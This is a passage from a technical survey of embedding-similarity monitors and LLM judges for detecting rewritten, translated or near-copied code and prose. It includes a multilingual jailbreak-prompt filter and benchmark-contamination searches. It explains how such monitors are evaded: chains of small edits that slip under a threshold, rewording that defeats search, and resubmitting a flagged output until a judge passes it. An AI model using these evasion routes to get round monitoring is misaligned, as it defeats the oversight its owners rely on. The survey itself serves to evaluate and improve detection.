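Smaller edits move the embedding very little. In an appendix, *CreativeBench* (2026) measured distance (1 minus cosine similarity) with another model, CodeXEmbed. Renaming one variable moved a program by 0.0008, and reformatting it moved it by 0.0045. Adding comments until the text grew from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.0333, about 40 times as far as the renaming. Solutions that different language models wrote for the same task were 0.0813 apart on average, a cosine similarity of 0.919. A monitor that flags similarities above 0.95 would catch all three cosmetic edits but miss an independent solution at the average distance.

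### Finding the same solution in another language

Sun and colleagues also tested whether programs that solve the same problem end up near each other. They took 3,712 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, with one solution each in C++, Java and Python. For each solution, the model ranked the 7,424 solutions in the other two languages by cosine similarity. The score is the share of solutions for which at least one of the two correct matches ranked in the top ten. A random ranking would score about 0.3%.

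A companion test used Google Code Jam entries by 50 authors per language. The task was to find other programs by the same author in the same language. Random ranking would score about 18%, because each author wrote roughly one in 50 of the programs.

| Model | Same problem, other language | Same author | Cosine after heavy unused code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeR | 99.6% | 48.1% | 0.779 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% | 0.913 |
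| Qwen3-4B | 99.0% | 33.2% | 0.895 |
| Voyage-Code-3 | 98.5% | 47.1% | 0.911 |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | 98.5% | 33.8% | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 94.2% | 41.3% | 0.901 |
| Doubao-Large | 86.5% | 60.1% | 0.943 |
| Ada-002 | 50.4% | 93.3% | 0.936 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 50.0% | 94.8% | 0.821 |
| BGE-M3 | 18.4% | 95.7% | 0.805 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 17.6% | 95.2% | 0.833 |
| E5-Base | 14.7% | 93.5% | 0.904 |
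| Llama-Embed-8B | 14.2% | 97.3% | 0.693 |
| UniXcoder | 12.6% | 88.8% | 0.547 |

Across the 14 models, the two retrieval scores have a correlation of −0.932, where −1 would be an exact straight-line trade-off. Models that group programs by author rely on names, layout and habits of expression, which a rewrite changes. They suit an owner who wants to identify a program's author, but are a poor choice for detecting disguised copies. A label such as "code model" is little help in choosing, since UniXcoder is a code model and came last.

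The trade-off may be less severe than the correlation suggests. The two tests use different contests, and only the same-problem search crosses programming languages, so a low score there may partly reflect differences between languages. *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same models within one collection, the C and C++ exercises of POJ-104. It used MAP@R, the measure from the InvPT experiments, which rewards placing all the correct matches at the top. Ada-002 scored 73%, text-embedding-3-large 72%, BGE-M3 43% and UniXcoder 30%. A monitor that uses Ada-002 may therefore work tolerably for programs in one language but miss about half of those translated into another.

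An embedding can also contain information about a program's function that has little effect on the cosine. Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier on the frozen embeddings to predict which algorithms a program used. Averaged over the three languages, the F1 was 52% for CodeR and 45% for Llama-Embed-8B. This gap is far smaller than the one in retrieval, where the scores were 99.6% and 14.2%.

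Training a classifier on stored embeddings takes much less compute than training a new embedding model. Moumoula, Kabore and colleagues did this with Ada-002 in *Cross-lingual Code Clone Detection* (2024). Their simple classifiers beat the language models of the time by about 2 percentage points on one cross-language dataset and 24 on another. The strongest of those models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, sometimes rejected a pair on the ground that code in different languages can't be a clone, so the comparison has little bearing on current language models.

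### Why a small shift is not detection

Ada-002 has one of the smallest shifts in the study, averaging 2.5 across all kinds and strengths of rewrite, compared with 7.6 for CodeR. Yet CodeR found a solution to the same problem for nearly every query, while Ada-002 did so for only half.

How far a rewrite moves a program's embedding doesn't by itself determine whether a monitor can detect it, because the monitor must also separate rewrites from other programs. Suppose one model gives a rewritten program a cosine of 0.94 with the original, but gives unrelated programs scores between 0.90 and 0.96. No threshold can separate the rewrite from all of them. If another model gives the same rewrite only 0.78 but no unrelated program more than 0.40, any threshold between 0.40 and 0.78 separates them, even though the rewrite moved the embedding much further.

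Ada-002 seems to place most code close together. When Li and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to pairs from BigCloneBench, ada-002 had a recall of 100% and a precision of 13.7%, which is what flagging every pair would give. At the same threshold, text-embedding-3-large had a recall of 20.5% and a precision of 67%.

A more informative measure divides the distance a rewrite travels by the typical distance between unrelated programs:

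relative shift = (1 − cos(original, rewrite)) / (1 − average cosine of unrelated pairs)

A relative shift of 0 means the embedding did not move, and 1 means the rewrite is as far from the original as an unrelated program would be. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) tracked functions through successive rounds of code review. The 2,501 functions that programmers edited kept an average cosine similarity of 0.990, while random pairs of functions averaged 0.909, so the relative shift is (1 − 0.990)/(1 − 0.909), or about 11%. The paper concludes that the purpose of nearly every function survived review. The similarity scores are weak evidence for that, since an edit that introduces a bug can leave the cosine just as high.

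Even a small relative shift can matter if other stored items are close by. In the study by Sun and colleagues, Voyage-Code-3 kept an average cosine similarity of 0.949 after heavy changes to names and layout, one of the higher values. But in *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, its results and those of every other model tested fell sharply when neutral or random names replaced the original ones.

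### Small edits that change the function

The hardest non-matches are near-copies, such as the version of `sum_even` that adds odd numbers. *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues, 2025) compares near-copies with real rewrites. The researchers took contest solutions that passed their tests and made 561 pairs by renaming variables, reformatting the code or inserting unused lines, then checked that the results still passed. They made another 561 pairs with changes such as swapping `+` with `−` or `==` with `!=`, and checked that the results failed. The table gives the average cosines.

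| Pair | Same function? | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | text-embedding-3-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original and cosmetic rewrite | Yes | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.82 |
| Original and function-changing edit | No | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.87 |
| Same task in two languages | Yes | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.70 |
| Simple and complex solution to one problem | Yes | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Solutions to different problems | No | 0.966 | 0.765 | 0.22 |

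In all three models, near-copies that changed a program's function scored higher on average than rewrites that preserved it. This is probably because the near-copies changed less text. Swapping an operator alters one or two characters, while renaming a variable alters every line that mentions it. With text-embedding-3-large, a threshold of 0.85 would flag the average near-copy and miss the average cosmetic rewrite. A threshold of 0.50 would flag the average pair in every equivalent group and exclude most unrelated code, but it would also flag nearly all the near-copies.

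Nikiema and colleagues recommend replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, and report improvements of 24% to 66% for CodeBERT. The gain comes from spreading the scores over a wider range. For vectors of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so both measures put pairs in the same order. CodeBERT's average score on the Euclidean scale was 0.758 for function-changing edits and 0.688 for cosmetic rewrites, which is still the wrong way round.

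Li and colleagues built a similar test from POJ-104 by having two versions of GPT rewrite each program, keeping or changing its function and keeping or changing its appearance. They ran the rewrites on test cases and measured how much the text had changed. They then tested BGE-M3, a general-purpose embedding model, with a threshold of 0.6, which had worked best for it on BigCloneBench. The model accepted all the equivalent versions but scored 0.25% on look-alikes with a different function, which corresponds to rejecting 2 of 813.

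This result is partly due to the threshold of 0.6. BGE-M3 also rejected only about 21 of the 548 programs that differed in both function and appearance, so unrelated code evidently tended to score above 0.6. The threshold came from BigCloneBench, which has many wrong labels, and was useless on other programs.

After Li and colleagues trained BGE-M3 on examples of all four kinds, it rejected 74% of the look-alikes and 84% of the other non-matches, and still accepted every equivalent version. Training on ordinary POJ-104 pairs raised the rejection rate for look-alikes to only 15%. This suggests that the training data must include look-alikes for a model to learn to reject them. However, the same language models and instructions produced the training and test examples, so part of the gain may depend on features peculiar to examples generated this way.

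Real software shows the same pattern. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* reports typical cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between vulnerable functions and their repaired versions across several code models, with a median of 0.993 for UniXcoder. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the average UniXcoder cosine between original and rewritten programs was 0.965 for the gentlest kind of rewrite, a light change to control flow. The two studies used different programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical security fix moves a UniXcoder embedding less than almost any harmless rewrite.

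In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, a function that reads a voltage and one that controls a light and a buzzer had a similarity score of 0.960, while two functions that set up the same kind of display scored only 0.713. The study used eight models with different score ranges and embedded comments and project descriptions along with the code, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the code.

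### Ranking well without a usable threshold

In retrieval tests such as the one on Codeforces, a model ranks a gallery of stored programs. The ranking always has a top item, even when the gallery contains nothing relevant, whereas a monitor has to determine whether there is a match at all.

An embedding model can rank every true match first and still have no single similarity threshold that separates matches from non-matches. Suppose one output scores 0.85 against its true match and 0.80 against the closest wrong item, while another scores 0.70 and 0.65. The true match ranks first both times, but a threshold low enough to catch the match at 0.70 also accepts the wrong item at 0.80. If the first output's true match were missing from the reference set, the monitor would raise a false alarm.

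Embeddings can also rank a correct program near the top without ranking it above buggy versions that are almost identical. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and stored one correct version of each function with up to four buggy versions, each a single edit away from the correct one. The best of 23 embedding set-ups, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, placed the correct version in the top ten for every description. It placed that version first for only 33.1% of descriptions, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among five versions.

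When Kapoor and Khan removed all the buggy versions of the target function, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked the correct version first 99.3% of the time. When they added one buggy version back, the figure dropped to 67.8%. The model reliably found code on the right topic, but its scores did little to distinguish working code from broken code.

At least one buggy copy scored higher than the correct version for 66.8% of descriptions with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A random order would give 80%, so Qwen3 did hardly better than chance. Flipped comparisons, the kind of edit that makes `sum_even` add odd numbers, were the hardest to detect, but buggy copies of every kind often scored higher than the correct version. Larger edits and combinations of two to four bugs in one function were no easier to detect.

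The queries in this test were English descriptions. A monitor compares code with code, so an exact copy would always score higher than a buggy one. The result is therefore more relevant to rewritten copies, which don't have that advantage.

### Moving a threshold to another model

Li and colleagues looked for the similarity threshold that gave each of eight models its best F1 on BigCloneBench. These thresholds ranged from 0.3 for UniXcoder to 0.8 for Ada-002 and CodeLlama. For CodeBERT and UniXcoder, even the best threshold gave an F1 of 24.1%, the same as flagging every pair as a clone.

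*Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* used a fixed similarity threshold to match functions. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of each function, and three models embedded the summaries rather than the code. A pair counted as a match if its similarity was above 0.8.

| Model | Clones accepted | Non-clones accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 31% | 16% |
| BERT-base | 85% | 72% |
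| CodeBERT | 93% | 100% |

The same threshold was strict for one model, but with CodeBERT every non-clone passed it. When the researchers ran CodeBERT on the code itself, every pair scored at least 0.9.

The format of the summaries also affected the results. On 153 pairs of functions without programmer comments, BERT-base scored 109 above the threshold, of which 82 were real clones. When the researchers had GPT-4o follow a fixed template for its summaries, 150 of the 153 pairs scored above it, apparently because the template's shared wording made almost all the summaries look alike.

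Tacheny proposes to correct each model's scores with an increasing function, fitted on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The simplest version is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where s is the cosine and the numbers a and b differ between models. Before this correction, a threshold of 0.8 gave a precision between 29.0% and 73.4%, depending on the model. Afterwards it gave between 78.9% and 85.9% for all six models and all three types of function that Tacheny tried. The stored embeddings don't change, so an owner can apply the correction without processing the reference set again.

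For code, the owner would need labelled program pairs instead of rated sentences. These pairs should resemble the outputs the monitor will check, because the corrected scores no longer agreed with people's ratings on datasets that used different rating instructions. The correction is an increasing function, so it can't change which of two pairs scores higher, and a near-copy that scored above a real rewrite will still do so.

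### Chains of small edits

If program A is functionally equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, however long the chain. Embedding similarity doesn't work this way, because each version can be above the similarity threshold with the one before it while the last is below the threshold with the first. This makes it easy to disguise a program through a series of small changes that preserve its function.

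Suppose each edit leaves a cosine of 0.995 with the version just before it. This is a realistic step, about the average for a light control-flow rewrite with Ada-002. A cosine of 0.995 corresponds to an angle of about 5.7 degrees. If every edit turns the embedding in the same direction, the angles add up, and the cosine with the stored original falls as follows:

| Edits | Angle from the original | Cosine with the original |
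| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 2 | 11.5° | 0.980 |
| 3 | 17.2° | 0.955 |
| 4 | 22.9° | 0.921 |
| 5 | 28.7° | 0.877 |

After five edits, the program is below a threshold of 0.90, although no single step looked like much of a change. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives the general rule for the lowest possible result of two steps:

cos(a, c) ≥ cos(a, b) × cos(b, c) − √(1 − cos(a, b)²) × √(1 − cos(b, c)²)

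For two steps that each have a cosine of 0.995, the right-hand side is 0.990 − 0.010 = 0.980, as in the table. The cosine between the start and end points equals this minimum only when both steps go in the same direction.

Edits reduce similarity much less when they move the embedding in unrelated directions. If each edit turns the embedding at right angles to all the earlier turns, the cosines multiply, so five edits leave a similarity of 0.995⁵, or about 0.975, and it takes 22 to get below 0.90. Some edits may cancel out, as when someone renames a variable and later restores the old name. Sun and colleagues measured single rewrites, not sequences, so their results don't show how quickly a real sequence of edits would evade a monitor.

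An owner could try to track successive rewrites by adding every flagged output to the reference set. The fifth version would then match the fourth, with a cosine of 0.995. But near-copies with a different function also have similar embeddings. Once the odd-number version of `sum_even` enters the reference set, the monitor will also flag rewrites of that function, and each false match the owner adds can bring in others even further from the original.

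## Reworded, reordered and translated prose

A monitor for prose works the same way as one for code, but its target is harder to define. Unlike a program, a paragraph has no inputs and outputs to test, so researchers need another way to decide whether two texts have the same content.

### What "the same content" means

Researchers usually ask people to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) had five raters judge whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases. For pairs made by swapping words, individual raters agreed with the majority 92.0% of the time on Quora questions and 94.7% of the time on Wikipedia sentences. One pair contained a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters said these were not paraphrases. The researchers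 kept only pairs on which at least four raters agreed, so their dataset leaves out doubtful cases that a monitor would still have to classify.

Under a stricter, logical test, two sentences have the same content if each follows from the other. "A penguin swam" implies "a bird swam", but the reverse is not true, so their content differs. In practice, a neural network trained on human-labelled examples usually makes this judgement.

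A third approach is based on what a reader could do with the text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training text as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. This is the closest of the three to functional equivalence, but it works in only one direction. A harder problem can duplicate an easier one that it includes, but not vice versa. It also depends on the reader, since a short summary of a procedure may be enough for an expert but useless to a beginner.

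These definitions can conflict. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found two school maths problems about family ages that differed only in names and numbers. They are not paraphrases, but anyone who can solve one can solve the other. Yang and colleagues left open whether such a pair should count as a match.

### Same words, different meaning

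PAWS contains 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "flights to Florida from NYC" but not the same as "flights from Florida to New York". A program made the pairs by swapping words of the same kind within a sentence or by translating a sentence into German and back. Swapping usually changed the meaning, while translation usually preserved it.

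Earlier datasets had few pairs like these. In a collection of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 pairs used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model could therefore do well by counting shared words, much as the names-only detector did on BigCloneBench. After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was 90.5% accurate on such pairs but 33.5% accurate on the Quora part of PAWS, where calling every pair a paraphrase would have scored about 31%.

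Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% without lowering it on ordinary pairs. A network that embedded each sentence separately and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, as a monitor does, improved only from 34.8% to 57.6%. That network was also much weaker than BERT, so separate embedding may explain only part of the difference.

### Recent embedding models

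Newer models do better on such pairs but still make many mistakes. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, tested them across more than 275 languages as follows:

1. Convert an English sentence into a graph of who did what to whom.
2. Make one change to the graph: negate a statement, swap two roles, replace a word with its opposite, or replace it with a more general term.
3. Generate an English sentence from the changed graph.
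4. Check whether a translation of the original sentence is closer to the original than to the changed version.

Guessing would score 50%. LaBSE, a model built for finding translations, came second overall with an average of 87.9%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 80.1%, although it has roughly ten times as many parameters. Negation was the easiest change to detect, and the other three were about equally hard. The averages are pulled down by many rare languages, for which scores were lower. They may also be inflated, because a program generated the changed sentences but not the originals, and a model might sometimes have picked the original only because the changed one was awkward.

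Longer texts were harder, with scores 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. It compares two long sentences about research grants that are identical except that one says funding "may very well be available" instead of "may be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

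*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to how embedding models learn. They infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. But the vector can still contain the negation, even though plain cosine similarity makes poor use of it, as with algorithms in code embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that match images with captions, adding "not" moved the text embeddings in a fairly consistent direction.

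### Word overlap as the hidden variable

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the texts Frias collected, word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair) was about 72% between an instruction and its reversal, and about 6% between an instruction and a full rewording. Similarity scores that depend on wording will therefore tend to be higher for reversals than for faithful rewordings.

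Frias also tested a deployed check meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original. It raised an alarm when the cosine between the two fell below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.832. An embedding monitor raises its alarm when the cosine is high, so it would flag all 56 as matches. The scores were more misleading when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than when an instruction was negated.

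The embeddings did carry some information about meaning. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap, the two best models separated them with an AUC of 79% to 90%. But the best thresholds for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by a median of 0.26, so no single threshold suited both. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and one person labelled them.

On less carefully chosen pairs, embeddings can match a large language model. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports scores of 86.5 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 83.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on classifying text pairs. Both scored 88.5 on rating how similar sentences are. Embeddings that do well on ordinary pairs may still do badly on reversals, just as those that do well on contest solutions may do badly on near-copies of a program.

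### Semantic codebooks in four languages

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested an embedding monitor on translated text. The monitor filters users' prompts to a language model rather than the model's outputs, but the matching works the same way for both. Its reference set, or codebook, holds 13,811 English prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. The monitor compares embeddings from BGE-M3, a multilingual model, and blocks any prompt that matches a stored one.

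The test prompts came from four public collections, in English and in machine translation. Two programs each translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving six translated versions of each collection. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of at most about 1%.

| Test collection | English | Translated versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
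| 2: mostly standard attack templates | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| 3: varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| 4: broad range of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

Translation lowered recall by 4 to 13 percentage points on the second collection, far less than the difference between collections. Most prompts in the fourth collection probably had no close counterpart in the codebook, and a similarity monitor can only find variations of what it stores. The low recall there is therefore not mainly a failure to recognise rewrites.

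The results on the first collection are more surprising, because its prompts came from the same source as the codebook. Its harmless prompts also seem to have resembled the stored ones. Keeping false alarms near 1% in English required a threshold of 0.79 on this collection, compared with 0.60 on the second. A threshold chosen on one stream of text may therefore be much too loose or too strict for another.

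The difference between embedding models was also larger at low false positive rates than in AUC. On one Chinese version of the first collection, BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large had AUCs of 78% and 73%, but their recall at the 1% false positive limit was 21.6% and 4.8%.

Enlarging the reference set did not solve the problem. The filter uses the highest cosine, and adding an item can raise that value but never lower it. At a looser threshold on the first collection in English, a quarter of the codebook gave a recall of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 63.2%. The full codebook raised recall by about 3 points, to 98.1%, and the false positive rate by about 17 points, to 80.1%.

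Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter reduced successful attacks on three language models by an average of 96.2% on the first collection and 18.6% on the fourth. To reach 96.2%, the filter must have raised many false alarms. For one Russian version, the published counts imply that it blocked 492 of 500 unsafe prompts, but its recall was only 22% when false alarms were limited to 1%.

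### Rephrased test questions in training data

Developers test language models on fixed sets of questions, and a model that was trained on those questions will score too high. They therefore search the training data for copies, most often by looking for long runs of identical words. Yang and colleagues showed that rewording easily defeats this search. They had a language model rephrase the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and trained Llama 2 13B on the rephrased questions. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, although a search for shared runs of ten words found none of the rephrased questions.

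They then compared ways of detecting the rephrasings. For each subject, they used 100 pairs that matched an original question with its rephrasing, plus 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 in percent for two of the three subjects. Flagging every pair would score 66.7%.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
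| Shared run of ten words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, Multi-QA model | 98.5 | 17.9 | 80.5 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 93.4 | 93.9 | 11.1 | 98.5 |
| LLM judge after embedding search | 96.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

The Multi-QA model did slightly better than the judge on reworded algebra questions, but both embedding models' results varied far more than the judge's. The multilingual model's F1 of 11.1% means it caught at most 11 of the 100 reworded history questions, even though it caught nearly all the Chinese ones. The reason is unclear. Both embedding models used a threshold of 0.5, and Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.4 would match many unrelated algebra questions, while 0.8 would work for algebra but miss rephrased sociology questions.

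The judge first used an embedding search to find the stored texts most similar to each question, then used GPT-4 to decide whether any of them was a rephrasing. This costs less than checking every stored text with GPT-4, but the judge misses any rephrasing that the search doesn't retrieve.

In 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues used the same design on a larger scale. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of the training data for Olmo 3, an open language model, and searched it for duplicates of programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash judged samples of the closest matches, and a stronger model checked the pairs Gemini flagged. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of a set of harder Codeforces problems.

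The share of pairs that were real duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity, but even above 0.8 it was only 60% to 85%. The closest match was a duplicate for just 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so most of the duplicates were further down the list. These figures don't measure how many duplicates the embedding search missed, because the judge checked only the pairs the search found.

Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the methods together caught 10.9%. On MBPP, all the methods together caught 0.57%. The method that flagged any pair with a UniXcoder similarity of at least 0.8 caught 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates.

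The judge also made mistakes on 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent problems, but it missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training text posed a more general problem than the test question, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. About 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate a given MBPP problem, so a judge that checked every text and wrongly accepted 5% of non-duplicates would raise about 500 false alarms for every four real matches.

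Spiesberger and colleagues also trained two smaller language models on the judge's labels. On new pairs, these models had a precision of 97% to 98% and a recall of 84% to 89%. The scores measure agreement with the judge, including any mistakes it made, but a smaller model like these could serve as a second step that takes less compute than a large model.

### Which lessons from code apply

Training on difficult pairs helps with both code and prose, but it helps less on unfamiliar material. One network trained on ordinary Quora pairs scored 46.0% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, measured by area under the precision-recall curve. Adding PAWS's Quora pairs to the training data raised this to 70.5%, while adding its Wikipedia pairs raised it to 92.9%. Frias tried to correct cosine scores for word overlap and averaged 75.0% accuracy across the two classes, but only 53.3% on texts from a separate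 writing session, where guessing would get 50%.

Translation seems to be less of a problem for prose than for code. Sun and colleagues tested 14 models on finding a matching program in another programming language, and half of the models succeeded for about half of their queries or fewer. Multilingual text models probably do better because they can learn from huge collections of human translations. They still need training on the language in question, as the Multi-QA model's results on Chinese show.

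The methods for undoing rewrites don't carry over to prose, because prose has no standard form that every rewording can be converted to. Translating every output into English would remove differences in language but not in wording.

Disputes over whether two paragraphs match have to go back to human raters, because prose can't be run the way programs can, where a single test can show a difference. The raters may also disagree, as they did on the question about music, where they split three to two.

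## Checking equivalence with language models, tests and proofs

When an embedding monitor flags two programs as a match, a slower check can confirm or reject the match before anyone acts on it. A language model can compare the two texts, a computer can run both programs on the same inputs, or a proof can cover every possible input. These checks take far more work than comparing vectors, so they are practical mainly for the few pairs with the highest similarity scores.

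### Language models on mechanically rewritten code

An LLM judge is a language model that receives both programs in one prompt, with a question such as whether they always give the same output. It needs at least one model call per pair. The answer is usually yes or no, so the judge doesn't need a similarity threshold.

Early language models were bad at checking whether programs are functionally equivalent. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) built SeqCoBench by editing short Python exercises, with some edits preserving a program's function and others changing it. They scored each model by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Seven of eight language models scored lower than ChrF, a simple measure of how many short runs of characters two texts share.

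Newer models get nearly perfect scores on this kind of test. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini judged 97% of 500 SeqCoBench pairs correctly. *SCRBench* applies up to five edits to one program, and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, still judged 99.7% of 4,500 pairs correctly. It needed to be told to reason step by step to score this high, which makes each call more expensive. With the basic prompt, its accuracy was 88.0% overall and 79.3% on pairs with five edits.

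Accuracy alone may not show that a judge strongly favors one answer. In the same test, GPT-4.1-nano rejected 99.3% of non-equivalent pairs but accepted only 11.6% of equivalent ones, so it would have missed most rewrites.

A model can also give a correct verdict without identifying the difference between two programs. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, but when asked which kind of edit had changed a program's function, it gave the right answer only 54.4% of the time, compared with 97.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. A person reviewing alarms therefore can't rely on a weaker judge's explanation, even when its verdict is right.

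### Copies, near-copies and independent solutions

The exercises in these tests are only a few lines long. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) uses longer programs from programming contests to build CETBench, a set of 4,800 Python pairs. Each pair was given one to five edits, chosen from seven kinds that include renaming, reordering and loop conversion. Each kind has a harmless version and a harmful one, such as a loop conversion that updates the counter wrongly. The contest problems' own tests confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

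The table shows the percentage of pairs that three OpenAI models judged correctly. In the first two rows, the models judged pairs of programs that had been identical before they were edited. The pairs in the other rows were not edited.

| Pair | Same function? | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program and rewritten copy | Yes | 97.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Program and copy with a harmful edit | No | 81.0 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
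| Two correct solutions to one problem | Yes | 72.8 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
| Correct and incorrect solution to one problem | No | 67.2 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Solutions to different problems | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The judges recognised most disguised copies and rejected most near-copies, whereas the embedding models in earlier tests could rarely tell the two apart. The judges were much worse at recognising independent solutions. GPT-5.1, the newest of the three, accepted only slightly more than half of them.

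GPT-5.1 may have been applying a stricter standard, since the prompts left out the problem descriptions and the models couldn't know which inputs to ignore. But that is unlikely to explain everything. When Oza and colleagues read the models' written reasoning, they found that models often failed to realise that two algorithms solved the same problem. In many correct rejections, the model objected to a harmless difference between the algorithms and overlooked the edit that had broken one of the programs.

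Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen3 a lot, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on copies with a harmful edit from 81.0% to 65.5%. Training on examples did more for small models. Before training, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder accepted every copy with a harmful edit. After training on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs, it rejected 89% of the harmful copies and still accepted 91% of the harmless rewrites.

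Language models judge equivalence less reliably when the programs are harder. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção paired accepted contest solutions with other accepted solutions and with failed ones, in C++, Java and Python, and included the problem description in the prompt. The best of their nine models, o4-mini, recognised 80% to 85% of equivalent pairs and rejected 83% to 93% of the others. It did about as well when the two programs were in different languages as when they were in the same one. But from the easiest problems to the hardest, its recall fell from 83% to 54% and its false positive rate rose from 5.5% to 33%.

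Stronger models correct some of these errors. The researchers collected 81 pairs on which o4-mini had disagreed with the label in at least two of three runs and gave them to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models judged 19 of the pairs correctly, while all three models misjudged 24. In 17 of the 81 cases, o4-mini had been right and the label was wrong. Four of those pairs had a real difference that the contest's tests had missed, and the other 13 came from problems that allowed several correct answers. Because the pairs were selected for o4-mini's apparent errors, these results don't give an overall error rate for the newer models.

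o4-mini also accepted more non-equivalent pairs when their CodeBERT embeddings were similar. A judge that checks an embedding monitor's alarms will see mostly pairs with similar embeddings, so it may raise more false alarms there than on a benchmark.

### Prompts, repeated questions and names

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with four prompts. One prompt asked whether two programs "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs", and the other three asked whether they were clones. On 1,400 pairs of Java contest solutions, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 83% with the first wording and at most 38% with the others. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 94.3%, a recall of 89.1% and no false alarms.

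With that prompt, o3-mini's F1 was 72 points lower on pairs from BigCloneBench with the same spread of textual similarity. Zhu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on contest code doesn't carry over to open-source software, but the benchmark's many wrong labels are at least as likely to explain the drop. More worryingly, no model given this prompt accepted every pair that was identical apart from names and layout. Zhu and colleagues suspect that different function names misled the models.

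They also submitted each of the contest pairs five times. With every prompt, o3-mini gave the same answer all five times for more than 90% of the pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for at least 40%. F1 still varied by only about 3 points between submissions, apparently because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. But even with a stable F1, someone could keep resubmitting a program that raises an alarm until it passes. On the harder pairs of Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, o4-mini gave inconsistent answers across three runs for 162 of 900 pairs, or 18%. Taking a majority vote would reduce this problem but multiply the number of model calls.

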